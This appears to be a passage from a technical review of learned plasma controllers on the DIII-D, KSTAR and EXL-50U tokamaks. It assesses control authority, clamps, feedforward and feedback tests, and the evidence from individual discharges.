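The controller that Sorokin and colleagues tested in 2026 removed one of these restrictions. It receives the target shape as 11 numbers, so operators can change the target without retraining. During training, the target switched every quarter of a second to one of 120 shapes from past DIII-D discharges, chosen at random.

In shot 205580, the team moved the X-point's target 5 cm closer to the machine's central axis, from 1.36 m to 1.31 m, and the X-point's horizontal position followed closely. They also compared this shot with shot 205576, in which the target for the plasma's centre was 2.5 cm further out. The two plasmas were clearly separated in the expected direction.

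The total X-point error, which combines the horizontal and vertical distances, was less satisfactory. The table compares the result on the machine with runs of the learned and conventional controllers in the GSevolve simulator.

| Target | Conventional, simulated (cm) | Learned, simulated (cm) | Learned, on DIII-D (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot 205576, fixed shape | 1.04 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| Shot 205580, X-point at 1.36 m | 1.42 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
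| Shot 205580, X-point at 1.31 m | 2.76 | 2.63 | 4.15 |

The horizontal position followed its target closely in shot 205580, so most of the 4.15 cm error must have been vertical. The earlier controllers had the same weakness. The team's possible explanation for the largest error is a constant offset in the magnetic readings. That can't by itself explain why the error was 6.91 cm in one shot and 2.80 cm in the other, because the offset should have been present in both. The network might, for example, also be more sensitive to the offset at some target shapes.

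The average shape error on the machine ranged from 2.58 to 3.41 cm, compared with less than 1.2 cm in most of the 2025 discharges. The two papers average over different points on the boundary, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a network that covers 120 shapes may well be less accurate than one trained to hold a single shape.

The coil wiring was still a limitation. In simulation, the hardest extreme target was the one with the X-point furthest from the central axis, and its X-point error was 8.21 cm. Reaching it required large changes in coil current, but the supply voltage was fixed and the patch panel further restricted how the coils could be used.

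### On target from the first discharge?

The 2025 preprint claims that the controllers reached their targets "from the first discharge without additional tuning or modifications". The claim also appears in Next Step Fusion's publication list, but not in the conference paper.

The networks went from simulation to the machine with no reported adjustment of their weights between shots, and they held the plasma in the first test. Conventional shape control on DIII-D can need far more attention during experiments. Walker, Humphreys and Schuster describe operators changing gains by hand to suit different coils and plasmas, or to stop the shape from oscillating.

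But the first discharge had help from the conventional vertical loop, and in the second the boundary moved towards the wall. After the first session, the team changed the training method and trained new controllers, which produced the 11-shot statistics. This retraining was still a form of tuning, though doing it on a computer between sessions saved experimental time. Sorokin and colleagues also report several hundred preliminary training runs for their later project. Whether the controllers reached their targets depends on the tolerance, since the vertical position of the X-point was still about 4 cm off after retraining.

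The company's public account after the first session was more cautious. NEI Magazine reported nine successful discharges but not the number of attempts, and Zolotarev declined to claim improved performance before peer review. The journal version of the preprint, published in January 2026, has a narrower title, *Demonstration of reconstruction-free static magnetic control of DIII-D plasma*. "Static" is accurate because each of those networks could hold only the shape it had trained for.

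## Heating and pressure control on DIII-D: limits on range, rate and actuator

The magnetic controllers on DIII-D sent a command to each shaping coil 4,000 times a second. Learned controllers for heating and pressure typically request a total beam or microwave power every 10 to 50 ms, and other software selects which devices to switch on. The conventional loops for plasma current, position and shape stay active throughout. A bad heating request can still push the plasma into an instability and end the discharge. But the pressure responds slowly enough for software to check each request first, and engineers can set limits at several points between the controller and the heating devices.

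### From a request to a beam

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* sorts the machine's control software into three levels. Level 3 algorithms work toward an experiment's goals, such as a target normalised beta. Level 2 algorithms turn a general request into settings for individual devices, and Level 1 algorithms calculate the hardware commands. Level 2 software can reject a beam power outside its configured limits, which the designers compare to a physics operator telling an experimenter that a requested plasma is out of reach.

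DIII-D has eight neutral beams, and Level 2 software adjusts their average power by switching them on and off. The gyrotrons, which are tubes that generate microwaves, work similarly. A 1 MW gyrotron that is repeatedly on for 2 ms and off for 2 ms delivers about 0.5 MW on average.

Microwaves also have to be aimed. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) describes ECHO, an algorithm that receives a target for how the heating should vary from the plasma's centre to its edge. For each gyrotron, a neural network predicts where the power would go at a range of mirror angles. ECHO then searches, within hardware limits, for the combination of angles and on-off ratios that best matches the target. If a gyrotron fails during the shot, ECHO recalculates with the remaining ones. A learned component can therefore also work below the controller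 that sets the target.

The mirrors turn by about 5° in 100 ms, which moves the heated region by about 0.075 on a scale from 0 at the plasma's centre to 1 at its edge. A move of 0.15 therefore takes about 200 ms, whatever the controller requests. This limit applies to every controller, so it does not count as limited authority in the sense used here.

### PACMAN, block by block

PACMAN, the framework that hosts several of DIII-D's networks, works at Level 3. In each cycle, data passes through four blocks:

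1. The input block collects the latest measurements and checks them for faults. It also smooths signals such as beam power, which jumps each time a beam switches.
2. The model block runs the network, provided that its inputs are valid.
3. The controller block turns the network's output into a request for an actuator.
4. The output block looks for conflicting requests, applies final limits and passes the result to Level 2.

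Networks in the model block can't exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers in the controller block. Engineers have to package two networks as one model if they need to work together. This rule prevents one network from delaying another, and it would allow them to run in parallel in future.

A controller with a faulty input issues no command, which can be more dangerous than issuing a bad one. The danger depends on what Level 2, the software below the controller, does when no request arrives. Suppose the controller has cut the beam power from 8 to 5 MW because an instability seemed likely, and then a temperature signal fails. If Level 2 holds the last request, the power stays at 5 MW, which is probably safe for a while. If it returns to a programmed value of 8 MW, it restores the conditions that prompted the cut. But holding the last request would be the worse choice if the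 controller had just raised the power to its maximum.

The earlier pressure experiment by Abbate and colleagues used the opposite rule, so its controller kept acting on old pressure values. PACMAN's check for old data would have stopped those commands but would not have supplied the right ones. Its designers suggest adding default actions, such as a planned shutdown of the plasma. A shutdown seems excessive for a single missing measurement, so in practice the controller should probably hold the last request briefly and start a shutdown only if the fault persists.

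PACMAN handles conflicts in a similar way. If two controllers send conflicting requests for the same actuator, it sends neither and informs the operators. For example, one controller might request less beam power to calm Alfvén eigenmodes while another requests more to maintain the pressure. Each controller could have passed every test on its own, yet together they would leave the beams without a new command. The designers call this approach naive and propose letting one controller set a base level and another add a small correction.

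The final limits, or clamps, set a minimum and maximum for beam power, microwave power, gas-valve voltage, mirror angle and the currents in certain coils. Many of them duplicate limits at lower levels by design. A clamp checks only whether a value is permitted, so it doesn't block a permitted beam power that is wrong for the present plasma.

### How much the network decides

The controllers that have run in PACMAN differ widely in how much they leave to the network:

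| Control task | Network's output | How it becomes a request | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfvén eigenmodes | Strength of the waves | Proportional rule for beam power | Minimum and maximum power, rate of change |
| Tearing modes | Probability of a tearing mode | Thresholds for re-aiming each gyrotron | Choice of two aims |
| Plasma profiles | Simplified description of the plasma | Optimiser for beams, microwaves and gas | Hardware limits, included in the calculation |
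| Pressure and heat insulation | Beam and microwave powers | Conversion to individual beams | Final clamps |

The network has the least influence in the Alfvén eigenmode controller. The change in beam power is

ΔP = Kp·(target strength − detected strength)

where an operator chooses the gain Kp. If the network wrongly detected strong waves for a whole shot, the power would fall to its minimum, no faster than the rate limit allows, and stay there. Engineers can therefore work out the worst case before the test. They can also load new network weights during an experimental session, so the records need to show which version ran in each shot.

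The tearing-mode controller changes only where the microwaves go. When the predicted probability rises above 10%, the first gyrotron switches from driving current in the outer plasma to aiming at the layer where the most dangerous tearing modes form. Above 20%, the second gyrotron switches too, and so on. The software smooths the probability before comparing it with these thresholds, so that one bad reading doesn't move a mirror. A false alarm sends some of the microwaves to the wrong place but leaves the requested power unchanged.

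*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the session that tested this scheme, shots 199597 to 199607. In the first three discharges, the gyrotrons were not actively re-aimed, and the predictor correctly classed all three as unstable. In the first, it gave the warning about 400 ms before the tearing mode appeared. If the PCS calculated these predictions live, the team in effect ran the predictor in shadow on the same day as it tested the controller. Two discharges with more microwave power then stayed stable, as predicted. In the last three, the team restored the unstable conditions and let the controller re-aim the gyrotrons, and no tearing modes appeared.

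This order is sensible for a first test, and the early shots provide a comparison for the later ones. The predictor was right in nine of the 11 shots. Both failures came at a lower plasma current, when a different instability triggered the tearing modes. The predictor could not detect this sequence because the team had left the relevant magnetic signals out of its inputs.

In the profile controller, a network converts the measured profiles into about ten numbers that change almost linearly. An optimiser then calculates the beam power, torque, microwave power and gas flow that should bring the plasma closest to its targets, taking the actuator limits into account. If the beams are already at full power, the optimiser can search for a solution that uses the other actuators.

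A policy trained by reinforcement learning had the most authority. In shot 204975, it had to follow a target for normalised beta and create an internal transport barrier, a region of the plasma that loses heat unusually slowly. One network estimated the state of the barrier and selected one of three other networks, which set the microwave power and the beam power for the centre and the outer plasma. Conventional code divided the beam power among the beams, and the clamps applied the machine's safety limits.

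This gives the learned controller nearly full authority over a small control task. It also creates a handover inside the controller, because the requested powers could jump whenever the first network selects a different network. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes the experiment as a success but gives no tracking errors.

### A choice of three ramps

The pressure experiment of Abbate and colleagues, shot 187076, used the network only for prediction. The network predicted the plasma's pressure and temperature 200 ms ahead for each of three options, in which the beam power fell steadily, stayed constant or rose steadily. A simple algorithm chose the option with the smallest predicted error, applied its first step and repeated the procedure 10 ms later. The algorithm could not request a faster change than the ramps allowed, however wrong the predictions were.

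The algorithm took over the beams at 1.35 seconds. The missing pressure signal spoiled much of the first phase. At 2.0 seconds, the team switched to controlling temperature alone, with a target of 3 keV (about 35 million °C) at the centre. The algorithm raised the beam power, then lowered it as the temperature rose slightly past the target. This was the right response, and the team obtained it without tuning any gains by hand. But the phase lasted only half a second, too short to show whether the temperature would have settled.

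At 2.5 seconds, the temperature target rose to 6 keV. The beams were already at maximum power, so the algorithm could not add more. An instability had also begun to grow, and the temperature stayed near 3 keV.

Another problem was that the team had trained the network on the beam power that reached the plasma, but during the shot it received the power that the beam software had requested. The two are nearly the same while the beams work properly, but if a beam failed, the network would predict the effects of heating that the plasma was not getting.

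### Feedback before feedforward

Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, built a model of the plasma from 15,534 past shots spanning 18 years of DIII-D operation. They trained a policy entirely inside that model. The policy requested a total power and a total torque from the eight neutral beams. Conventional software worked out how to switch each beam to meet both requests, which was possible because two of the beams pointed against the plasma's direction of rotation. The other actuators mostly followed a recorded reference shot.

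The policy had two targets, normalised beta and the difference in rotation speed between two layers of the plasma. On the machine, the team let it control only one beam quantity at a time:

| Shot | Commanded by the policy | Fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191611 | Beam power | Torque, 2 Nm | Followed rising targets for normalised beta, then oscillated and disrupted |
| 191614 | Nothing | Power and torque settings chosen in advance | Reached the target for normalised beta, but not for rotation |
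| 191616 | Torque | Power, 5 MW | Followed the rotation targets poorly |

Shot 191614 tested the plasma model rather than the policy. The team used the model to find the best constant settings, 3.6 MW and 2.1 Nm, and programmed them as feedforward. The shot numbers show that the team had already tried feedback control, in the discharge that disrupted. The paper describes the feedforward test first, which would have been the cautious order.

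In that discharge, the policy reached the earlier targets but slightly overshot the last one, and the pressure began to oscillate. The team later found that a fault in its set-up made the beam power change by more than the policy had requested when the beams were near full use, as they were from 4.5 seconds. This has the same effect as raising the controller's gain, which can make a stable loop oscillate. For example, if a request for an extra 0.5 MW adds 1 MW, the gain has doubled.

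The team replayed the shot in its model without the fault. The simulated runs that could reach the higher pressures had no overshoot or oscillation. This makes the fault a plausible cause, but the team can't be sure, and it had no time to test a conventional controller under the same conditions. A shadow run would have missed the fault, because the fault occurred between the request and the beams. A feedforward test with a few programmed power steps at high beam use could have revealed it if the steps went through the same software.

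The rotation test shows a drawback of limiting a policy that was trained with more freedom. During training, the policy could change power and torque together. On the machine, its power output had no effect, but it had still learned to avoid torque changes that would disturb the pressure. The team thinks this may be why it tended not to make large torque changes. Limiting authority to one quantity makes a failure easier to trace, but it also tests the policy under conditions absent from its training.

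### Four actuators at once

Later DIII-D experiments gave a policy more actuators. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026), the policy set beam power, torque, gas flow and microwave power to control the plasma's rotation from centre to edge. In shot 203022, it took over at 1.5 seconds. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy sharply increased the gas flow and slightly reduced the torque. The rotation fell towards the target, but a steady offset remained.

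It is hard to tell from a single discharge how much of this the policy caused, because four actuators were moving and the model of the plasma is incomplete. The team says the gas alone could not account for the change, and the torque did not stay lower. They suggest that the plasma moved into a different state and remained there. At 4.5 seconds, the rotation near the centre jumped for no known reason, and it later returned towards the target without any action by the policy. Some gyrotrons and beams also malfunctioned during the session.

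The simulated version of the shot tracked its targets much better, but it had smooth measurements and no actuator delays. The team blamed the noisier live signals for much of the difference. In later work, Sonker and colleagues addressed this problem by training with imitations of the live signals. They also changed the reward to penalise errors that persist. The penalty uses a running sum I, updated every 20 ms:

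new I = 0.9 × old I + present error

Older errors count for less in the sum as new ones arrive, so if the error stays constant, the sum I levels off at ten times that error instead of growing without limit. The policy also receives this sum as an input. Like the average error the TCV team used, it encourages a correction but can't force the error to zero.

In simulated tests with imitation live signals, the new training reduced the total penalty for rotation errors from 1,032 to 405. The team also fed the policy recorded live signals from past shots, and its commands had a correlation of 0.968 with those it gave for the imitation signals.

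The team then tested one discharge for each task. Between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, the errors were:

| Quantity | Average target | Root-mean-square error | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (shot 206591) | 139 km/s | 27.4 km/s | 10.1 km/s too high |
| Electron temperature (shot 206589) | 1.40 keV | 0.72 keV | 0.56 keV too high |

The rotation result is reasonable for a first test, but the temperature error was about half the target. A constant offset accounted for about 60% of the squared error in temperature, compared with 14% in rotation. The temperature was already rising steeply when the policy took over, which made the task harder.

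In the rotation shot, the measured rotation jumped soon after the handover, largely because of a measurement error. The policy cut the beam power in response, and the rotation fell too far. A tighter rate limit would have made this cut more gradual, but it would also have slowed the response to a real change. A plausibility check on the measurement might have been better protection. The team acknowledges that training did not include sensor or actuator failures, although both are common on the machine.

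### More tolerance for risk in successive shots

Other machine-learning systems have adjusted the beams to avoid tearing modes. In one test, the system in *Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance* varied only the beam power. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) let a policy control both the total beam power and the shape of the plasma's upper half. The policy set targets for both, and conventional algorithms worked out the individual beams and coil currents. The team restricted the range of each quantity and kept the beam torque and the shape of the lower half fixed.

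The shots differed mainly in how much risk the policy was trained to allow. Training penalised the policy whenever the predicted tearability rose above a threshold, and the team trained separate policies with thresholds of 0.2 (shot 193277), 0.5 (shot 193280) and 0.7 (shot 193281). In shot 193282, the team added 1.8 MW of microwave heating on a fixed programme that the policy did not control.

Of the first three shots, only 193277 disrupted, even though it had the lowest threshold, which seems the cautious place to start. The policy often reduced the beam power to keep the tearability low. The team had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in H-mode, but had not included this limit in the training. When an instability approached at about 5.5 seconds, the power was already at its minimum, so the policy could not reduce it further, even though the prediction model could have given 300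 ms of warning.

One discharge per threshold is too few to rank the settings. The failure does show that engineers should include every clamp in the training simulation, and that a limit meant to prevent one problem can block the response to another.

### What a clamp can hide

A clamp can also make a faulty controller look good. Suppose normalised beta settles at 0.25 for each megawatt of beam power, and the clamp limits that power to 8 MW. A faulty network always requests 20 MW, whatever its measurements. The clamp reduces this to 8 MW, so normalised beta settles at 2.0. If the target is also 2.0, the tracking error is zero. The fault appears only when the team lowers the target and the power stays at 8 MW.

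While a request is beyond the limit, a small change in the measurements does not change the applied command, so the loop's effective gain is zero and the command behaves like feedforward. A rate limit can also hide differences between requests. If the power can rise by only 1 MW in each cycle, requests for 2 MW more and 10 MW more produce the same first step.

Teams should therefore report how much of the control window each actuator spends at a limit:

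share at limit = time at a range or rate limit / length of the control window

A controller with a high share may still be working correctly, because full power may be right when the temperature is far below its target, as it was in the last phase of the experiment by Abbate and colleagues. But that phase provides almost no evidence that the algorithm would have reduced the power at the right time.

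The share needs a separate value for each actuator. In the temperature test of Sonker and colleagues, the policy used no microwave power because the plasma was already too hot. Microwave power can't go below zero, so the microwaves were at their lower limit while the beams were still responding. The discharge therefore tested feedback only through the beams.

To calculate the share, engineers need to log the request before the clamp and the command after it. They should also log the power the hardware delivers. The clamp has acted whenever the request and the command differ. A difference between the command and the delivered power can reveal a fault like the one in shot 191611, where the beam power changed by more than the policy had requested.

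## KSTAR: precomputed commands and learned parts inside conventional loops

On KSTAR, a tokamak with superconducting coils in Daejeon, South Korea, neural networks have influenced the plasma without taking over the whole control task. A team from Seoul National University used them for feedforward control. A policy trained by reinforcement learning computed the plasma current, shape and heating before the shot, and the machine followed this programme. Other KSTAR teams placed networks inside conventional feedback loops, where most of them supply a number that the loop needs.

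### A programme designed before the shot

*Feedforward beta control in the KSTAR tokamak by deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports the first experiments, which aimed at a chosen normalised beta. The team trained a network on five years of KSTAR data to imitate the plasma's response to the actuators. They then trained a policy on this virtual tokamak, with a reward that grew as normalised beta approached the target. For the real shots, they programmed KSTAR with the settings the policy had reached in simulation.

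Jaemin Seo's doctoral thesis, *Tokamak operation trajectory design with deep reinforcement learning in KSTAR* (2022), reports that the plasma reached its target "within the tolerance range". The normalised beta targets were 2.4 and 1.8 in the first case, 2.7 in the second and 3.5 in the third. *Machine-Learning-based 0D Parameter Control on KSTAR*, by Seo, Na and colleagues, reports that the team controlled normalised beta through the plasma's shape alone in some tests, and reached a value of about 3. If that plasma belonged to the third case, it missed its target by about 14%, which is a large error to count as within tolerance.

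A second policy had three targets at once: plasma pressure relative to the field of the plasma current (poloidal beta), the pitch of the field lines near the edge (q95), and how strongly the current concentrates in the centre (internal inductance, li). According to *Development of an operation trajectory design algorithm* (2022), the policy set the plasma current and boundary shape, and the programme it produced reached the targets in a KSTAR experiment.

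Seo, Na and colleagues, in *Simultaneous control of multiple 0D parameters by using deep reinforcement learning*, explain an earlier version, which they tested only in simulation. It used normalised beta in place of poloidal beta and chose nine settings: the plasma current, the power of three neutral beams and five shape parameters. The beams changed at once, and the other settings moved to their new values over one second. After another second, the software calculated the reward from the three errors:

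reward = −√{[(ΔβN/0.1)² + (Δq95/0.4)² + (Δli/0.04)²]/3}

The numbers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.04 set how much each error counts. The reward is −1 when the three errors equal these numbers, respectively.

The policy learned settings that took the simulated plasmas to their targets by a detour, because the current distribution takes about a second to settle and also affects the pressure. Seo and colleagues argue that a simple PID controller could hardly do this. But the reward depended only on the final state, so it did not discourage detours through conditions close to an instability. The simulation also held the magnetic field and the relative density at the values of one past shot, so a programme designed this way may miss its target if the density differs in the real shot.

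### Two meanings of "open loop"

Feedforward and shadow running are both open-loop tests, but the loop is open in different places.

| Mode | Live measurements reach the controller | Its commands reach the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Yes | No |
| Feedforward | No | Yes |
| Feedback | Yes | Yes |

Unlike a shadow run, a feedforward test can end the discharge, but it also shows how the plasma responds to the learned commands.

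In training, the KSTAR policy worked in a closed loop. It received the state of the simulated plasma, chose new settings and then received the resulting state. The team opened the loop by transferring only the settings to the real machine, where control was only partly feedforward. The settings specified a plasma current and a shape, and conventional loops presumably adjusted the coils to produce them, but nothing corrected the pressure.

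### What a feedforward test can measure

A feedforward test is good at exposing bias in the model used for training. Suppose a plasma's normalised beta settles at 0.25 per megawatt of beam power, but the learned model predicts 0.30. For a target of 2.4, the policy programmes 2.4/0.30 = 8 MW, and the plasma settles at 2.0. This 17% shortfall comes entirely from the model's error. A conventional integral term in the loop would raise the power to 9.6 MW and eliminate the tracking error, so the bias would show up only as 1.6 MW of unexpected beam power.

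A single shot isn't enough to distinguish this bias from chance, because gas from the walls or a weak beam could also lower the pressure. Repeating the same programme helps, because a bias shifts every shot in the same direction while random variation scatters the results. Repeated shots still test only the states along one programmed path.

A test with precomputed commands cannot assess feedback stability. Suppose two policies request 8 MW when the plasma is on target. For each unit of error in normalised beta, the first changes its request by 10 MW and the second by 60 MW. If the simulated plasma stays on target, both policies produce the same precomputed commands, and KSTAR would respond identically.

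With feedback, the two would behave very differently. Let the pressure respond with a time constant T of 100 ms, after a delay L of 20 ms. An oscillation of constant size is possible at the angular frequency ω where

arctan(ωT) + ωL = π

which gives about 84 radians per second, or 13 Hz. The loop gain at that limit is √(1 + ω²T²), or about 8.5. Dividing by 0.25 per megawatt gives a largest safe response of 34 MW per unit of error. The first policy would be stable and the second would not, though their feedforward results would match perfectly.

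A fixed programme also can't react to an instability. *Plasma Control RL*, a set of lecture slides, lists this as a limitation of the 2021 work. Seo's later policy for avoiding tearing modes on DIII-D received live measurements.

### Aiming microwaves with TorbeamNN

The other approach uses the network for a narrower task, which makes its errors easier to check. A microwave beam bends as it passes through the plasma and heats the electrons where its frequency matches the rate at which they circle the magnetic field lines. The PCS needs the heating location to aim the beam. The physics code TORBEAM calculates the beam's path, but even its simplified real-time version takes 10 to 20 ms.

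Rothstein, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *TorbeamNN*, trained neural networks to predict the TORBEAM code's results directly from the mirror angles, the plasma's shape, current and pressure, the magnetic field and three density values. They trained six networks, one for each combination of three microwave sources and two wave polarisations. For each network, they ran TORBEAM 647,267 times on 2,712 plasma states from 336 shots. On test data, the average error in the height of the heated spot was at most 0.2 cm.

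That figure may be too optimistic. Each plasma state appears in about 240 of the runs, with different mirror angles. If the team divided the runs at random, nearly every plasma state in the test data was also in the training data. The tests on the machine were more demanding.

On KSTAR's control computer, each network took 50 to 60 µs to run, more than 100 times faster than the real-time TORBEAM. The loop's total delay falls by much less, because the mirror starts to move only about 20 ms after it receives a command. Removing a calculation of up to 20 ms therefore cuts the total delay by about half at best.

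The team tested the network in two steps. They first moved one mirror through a preset sequence of angles while the PCS recorded the network's predictions without using them. After the shot, they compared the predictions with results from the full TORBEAM code. From 3 seconds onwards, the average difference was 0.28 cm. It was much larger before that, but the team traced the discrepancy to outdated sensor settings in the offline equilibrium reconstruction. These settings made the reference wrong, so the early part of the shot is of little use for judging the network.

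The prediction then served as feedback for a conventional PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term), which compared the predicted height with the target and moved the mirror. The controller took over at 5 seconds, after the plasma had settled. Between 5.1 and 15 seconds, the average error was 0.535 cm, even though a second, preprogrammed motion was turning the mirror sideways. Only one of the three mirrors could be steered by feedback at the time.

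This is the clearest example of staged commissioning in the published KSTAR work. The network ran passively on live data before any control loop depended on it. The main weakness is that the same code supplied both the training data and the reference for checking the network, as was also the case with TCV's reconstruction network. A measurement of where the electrons heated up would have been an independent check.

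### A density estimate and a wrong starting value

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Control of pedestal-top electron density using RMP and gas puff at KSTAR*, also replaced one slow calculation, which fits a full density profile to measurements of average density along five lines through the plasma. The conventional fit takes milliseconds. With a 900-parameter network in its place, the whole procedure takes about 120 µs.

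The network was trained on shots from 2022 and tested on shots from 2023. In between, KSTAR replaced its lower divertor, the part of the vessel that receives the exhaust, with a tungsten one, and the typical plasma shapes and densities changed. The median error was still only 1.85%. Testing on a later campaign is a better guide to future use than testing on a random split of old data.

A PI controller used the estimate to set two actuators. In-vessel coils can lower the density near the edge by disturbing the magnetic field there, and a gas valve can raise it. In shot 36999, the controller used only the coils to track a falling and rising target for five seconds, with a median error of 1.72%. In shot 37650, it used both actuators to track a more demanding target for three seconds, with a median error of 1.64%.

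The problems the team reports came from the software around the network. They had calculated the coil controller's gains from uncalibrated density data, which made the proportional gain about 1.7 times what calibrated data would have given. They suggest this caused the overshoot in the first shot.

The software also started its density value at zero, when the real density was about 5 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre. The gas controller would have responded to this false shortfall by requesting about 11 V from its proportional term alone. In shot 37650, the team therefore withheld the gas command for the first 0.1 seconds. The software smooths the density over 10 ms, so the false starting value had faded by then.

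### An input stuck at zero

A live test of exhaust control was less successful. Nitrogen injected near the divertor cools the exhaust before it reaches the metal plates. Enough cooling produces detachment, in which a layer of neutral gas shields the plates. Too much nitrogen can cool the core and end the discharge.

In *Detachment control in KSTAR with Tungsten divertor*, Gupta, Eldon and colleagues (2025) tried two signals for this task, each with a PI controller that set the nitrogen flow. The first signal came from probes in the divertor and needed no network. In shot 35857, the plasma followed its target closely and the discharge ran to its planned end.

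The second signal was an estimate of the heat reaching the divertor, from a network called DivControlNN. The team had trained the network on about 70,000 simulations of KSTAR with its old carbon divertor. They did not calibrate it against measurements, so they treated its output as being in arbitrary units.

To choose the gains, the team held the nitrogen valve open at a constant setting in shot 35854 and recorded how the estimate changed. The network ran on live data without controlling anything, so this was also a shadow run of the estimator. In the log, one input, the share of impurities in the plasma, stayed at exactly zero while nitrogen flowed in. This was a serious fault and among the easiest to spot, but the team found it only in later analysis. They closed the loop in shot 36161, about 300 shot numbers later, with the input still at zero.

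The fault also distorted the tuning. Without the impurity input, the network could detect nitrogen only through its effect on the core density, which responds slowly. A simple model fitted to the shadow data had a delay of 0.54 seconds. The team thought this was too long to be real and tuned the controller for 0.1 seconds instead. They calculated that the resulting loop could tolerate only 33 ms more than that, so the fitted delay, if right, was about four times the limit. The team later called the decision a likely mistake.

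When the loop closed at 7.5 seconds, the estimate started at a different level than in the earlier shots. The resulting large error drove the controller's gas command to its maximum, and the estimate overshot. A second burst of nitrogen followed when the target fell again. The plasma went into deep detachment and its core began to radiate strongly. Between 13 and 15 seconds, the estimate failed to follow a rising target. The controller could shut the valve but could not remove the nitrogen.

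Other accounts are more positive. *Latent Space Mapping* (2025), which describes the network's development, calls the same shot a successful demonstration that exceeded expectations. Nam, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Overview of the KSTAR Experiments and Future Plan* that the method enabled "precise regulation" of the ion current reaching the divertor. The detailed record of shot 36161 supports a weaker claim. The network ran in real time and the loop pushed the plasma into detachment, but the loop did not hold the level the team had asked for.

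### Dividing current among the edge coils

The in-vessel coils can also suppress ELMs, the bursts at the plasma's edge, by disturbing the edge field in a suitable way. But if the disturbance reaches too far into the core, it can cause a disruption. The result depends on how the current is divided among three rows of coils, and the physics code that calculates a good division takes tens of seconds.

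In *Highest Fusion Performance without Harmful Edge Energy Bursts in Tokamak*, Kim, Shousha and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, ML-3D, to imitate this calculation. Every millisecond, it takes the plasma current, pressure and shape from the real-time equilibrium reconstruction and sets the ratios and relative angles of the currents in the three rows. Its R² on test data was 0.91. A conventional rule sets the overall strength of the currents, raising it while a light sensor detects ELMs and lowering it once they stop. A filter smooths the commands because rapid changes could damage the coils.

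In shot 31873, the system switched on at 4.5 seconds and the ELMs stopped at 6.2 seconds, without any preprogrammed coil currents. By then, the team's measure of fusion performance had fallen from about 0.17 to 0.10. The conventional rule brought it back to 0.16 by 8.7 seconds by reducing the overall current.

The network's own contribution is harder to judge. The physics code calculated that the network's division of the current disturbed the core about as little as the standard setting did, and less in the early phase. This is encouraging, but the network was trained using the same code, so the calculation is not an independent check. The shot also doesn't show that the standard setting would have failed.

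ML-3D comes closest to a learned controller on KSTAR, because part of its output goes to the coils as a command. It sets how the coil current is divided, but not how large that current is.

### No published feedback policy

The four networks and the decisions left to conventional software are:

| Network | What it supplies | What conventional software decides |
|---|---|---|
| TorbeamNN | Location of the microwave heating | Mirror angle |
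| Density network | Density profile | Coil current and gas flow |
| DivControlNN | Estimated heat at the divertor | Nitrogen flow |
| ML-3D | Division of current among the coils | Overall coil current |

Nam and colleagues list several more learned systems from the 2023 and 2024 campaigns. One classifier detects when the plasma enters H-mode and can switch on the edge coils. *Machine learning-based preemptive RMP control for ELM-crash suppression in KSTAR plasmas* explains that the aim is to apply the field before the first ELM, at a moment that nobody can predict exactly. Another network predicts disruptions and triggers a massive gas injection. It controls only that action, but the action cannot be undone, so a false alarm ends a healthy discharge.

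Nam and colleagues also describe a "machine learning–based controller" for the position of the region near the divertor that radiates most strongly. The learned part they explain uses simpler detectors to estimate a two-dimensional picture of the radiation. It was trained on shots in which a special camera recorded the full picture. They don't make clear whether a network also computes the command.

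No published experiment appears to have used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control KSTAR through live feedback. The published policy tests went from simulation to feedforward, and the reports mention neither a shadow run nor a later feedback stage. Seo's thesis lists real-time feedback as future work. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) still cites the two feedforward papers for KSTAR, alongside work on feedback policies for other machines.

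Newer experiments may change this. KSTAR began another campaign in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *KSTAR Begins Full-Scale Experiments in Preparation for Future Fusion Reactors* (2025), and results often take a year or more to appear. Gu (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Herald Business in November that the institute that runs KSTAR is developing AI to test a reactor's design and operation virtually before anyone builds it.

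## What a passed stage proves: comparisons, sample sizes and untested conditions

Most published results from TCV, DIII-D and KSTAR rest on one or two discharges per controller. Before a team gives a network a longer window or another coil, it has to decide how much a successful discharge proves. The 2026 campaign on EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak in China, is a useful case because the team compared the learned and conventional controllers within the same shots.

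### Seven shots on EXL-50U

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, counted 95 disruptions in 251 recent shots and attributed 77% of the disruptions to vertical displacement. The conventional PID loop can usually hold a plasma to within millimetres when it rests against a limiter, but diverted plasmas commonly keep oscillating by about 5 cm.

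The learned controller handles only the vertical loop. It reads the plasma's height and sets the voltage on one coil circuit, between −180 and +180 V. The team trained it on a simulation reconstructed from a single discharge, then froze its weights. It took over for a set window in more than ten shots on the tokamak, and the plasma stayed under control within the window each time.

For seven of those shots, the team compared two consecutive 100 ms periods, with PID in control from 450 to 550 ms and the network from 550 to 650 ms. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm under both. The root-mean-square coil voltage, a measure of how hard the coil was driven, was lower under the network in all seven shots.

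Pairing the periods like this is a strength because shots differ in density, heating and wall condition, and comparing separate shots would mix those differences with the effect of the controller.

### Chance is not the only rival explanation

If the controllers were equally good, either would be equally likely to show the lower voltage in any one shot. The probability that the network would show the lower voltage in all seven would then be (1/2)⁷, or 1/128, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

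But the network always ran second. If an oscillation tends to die away between 450 and 650 ms, or the current is still settling, the coil has less to do in the later period whichever controller is running. The second controller would then almost always do better in all seven comparisons, and the figure of 1/128 would not be evidence that the network is better. Xing and colleagues note that this was "not a simultaneous A/B test".

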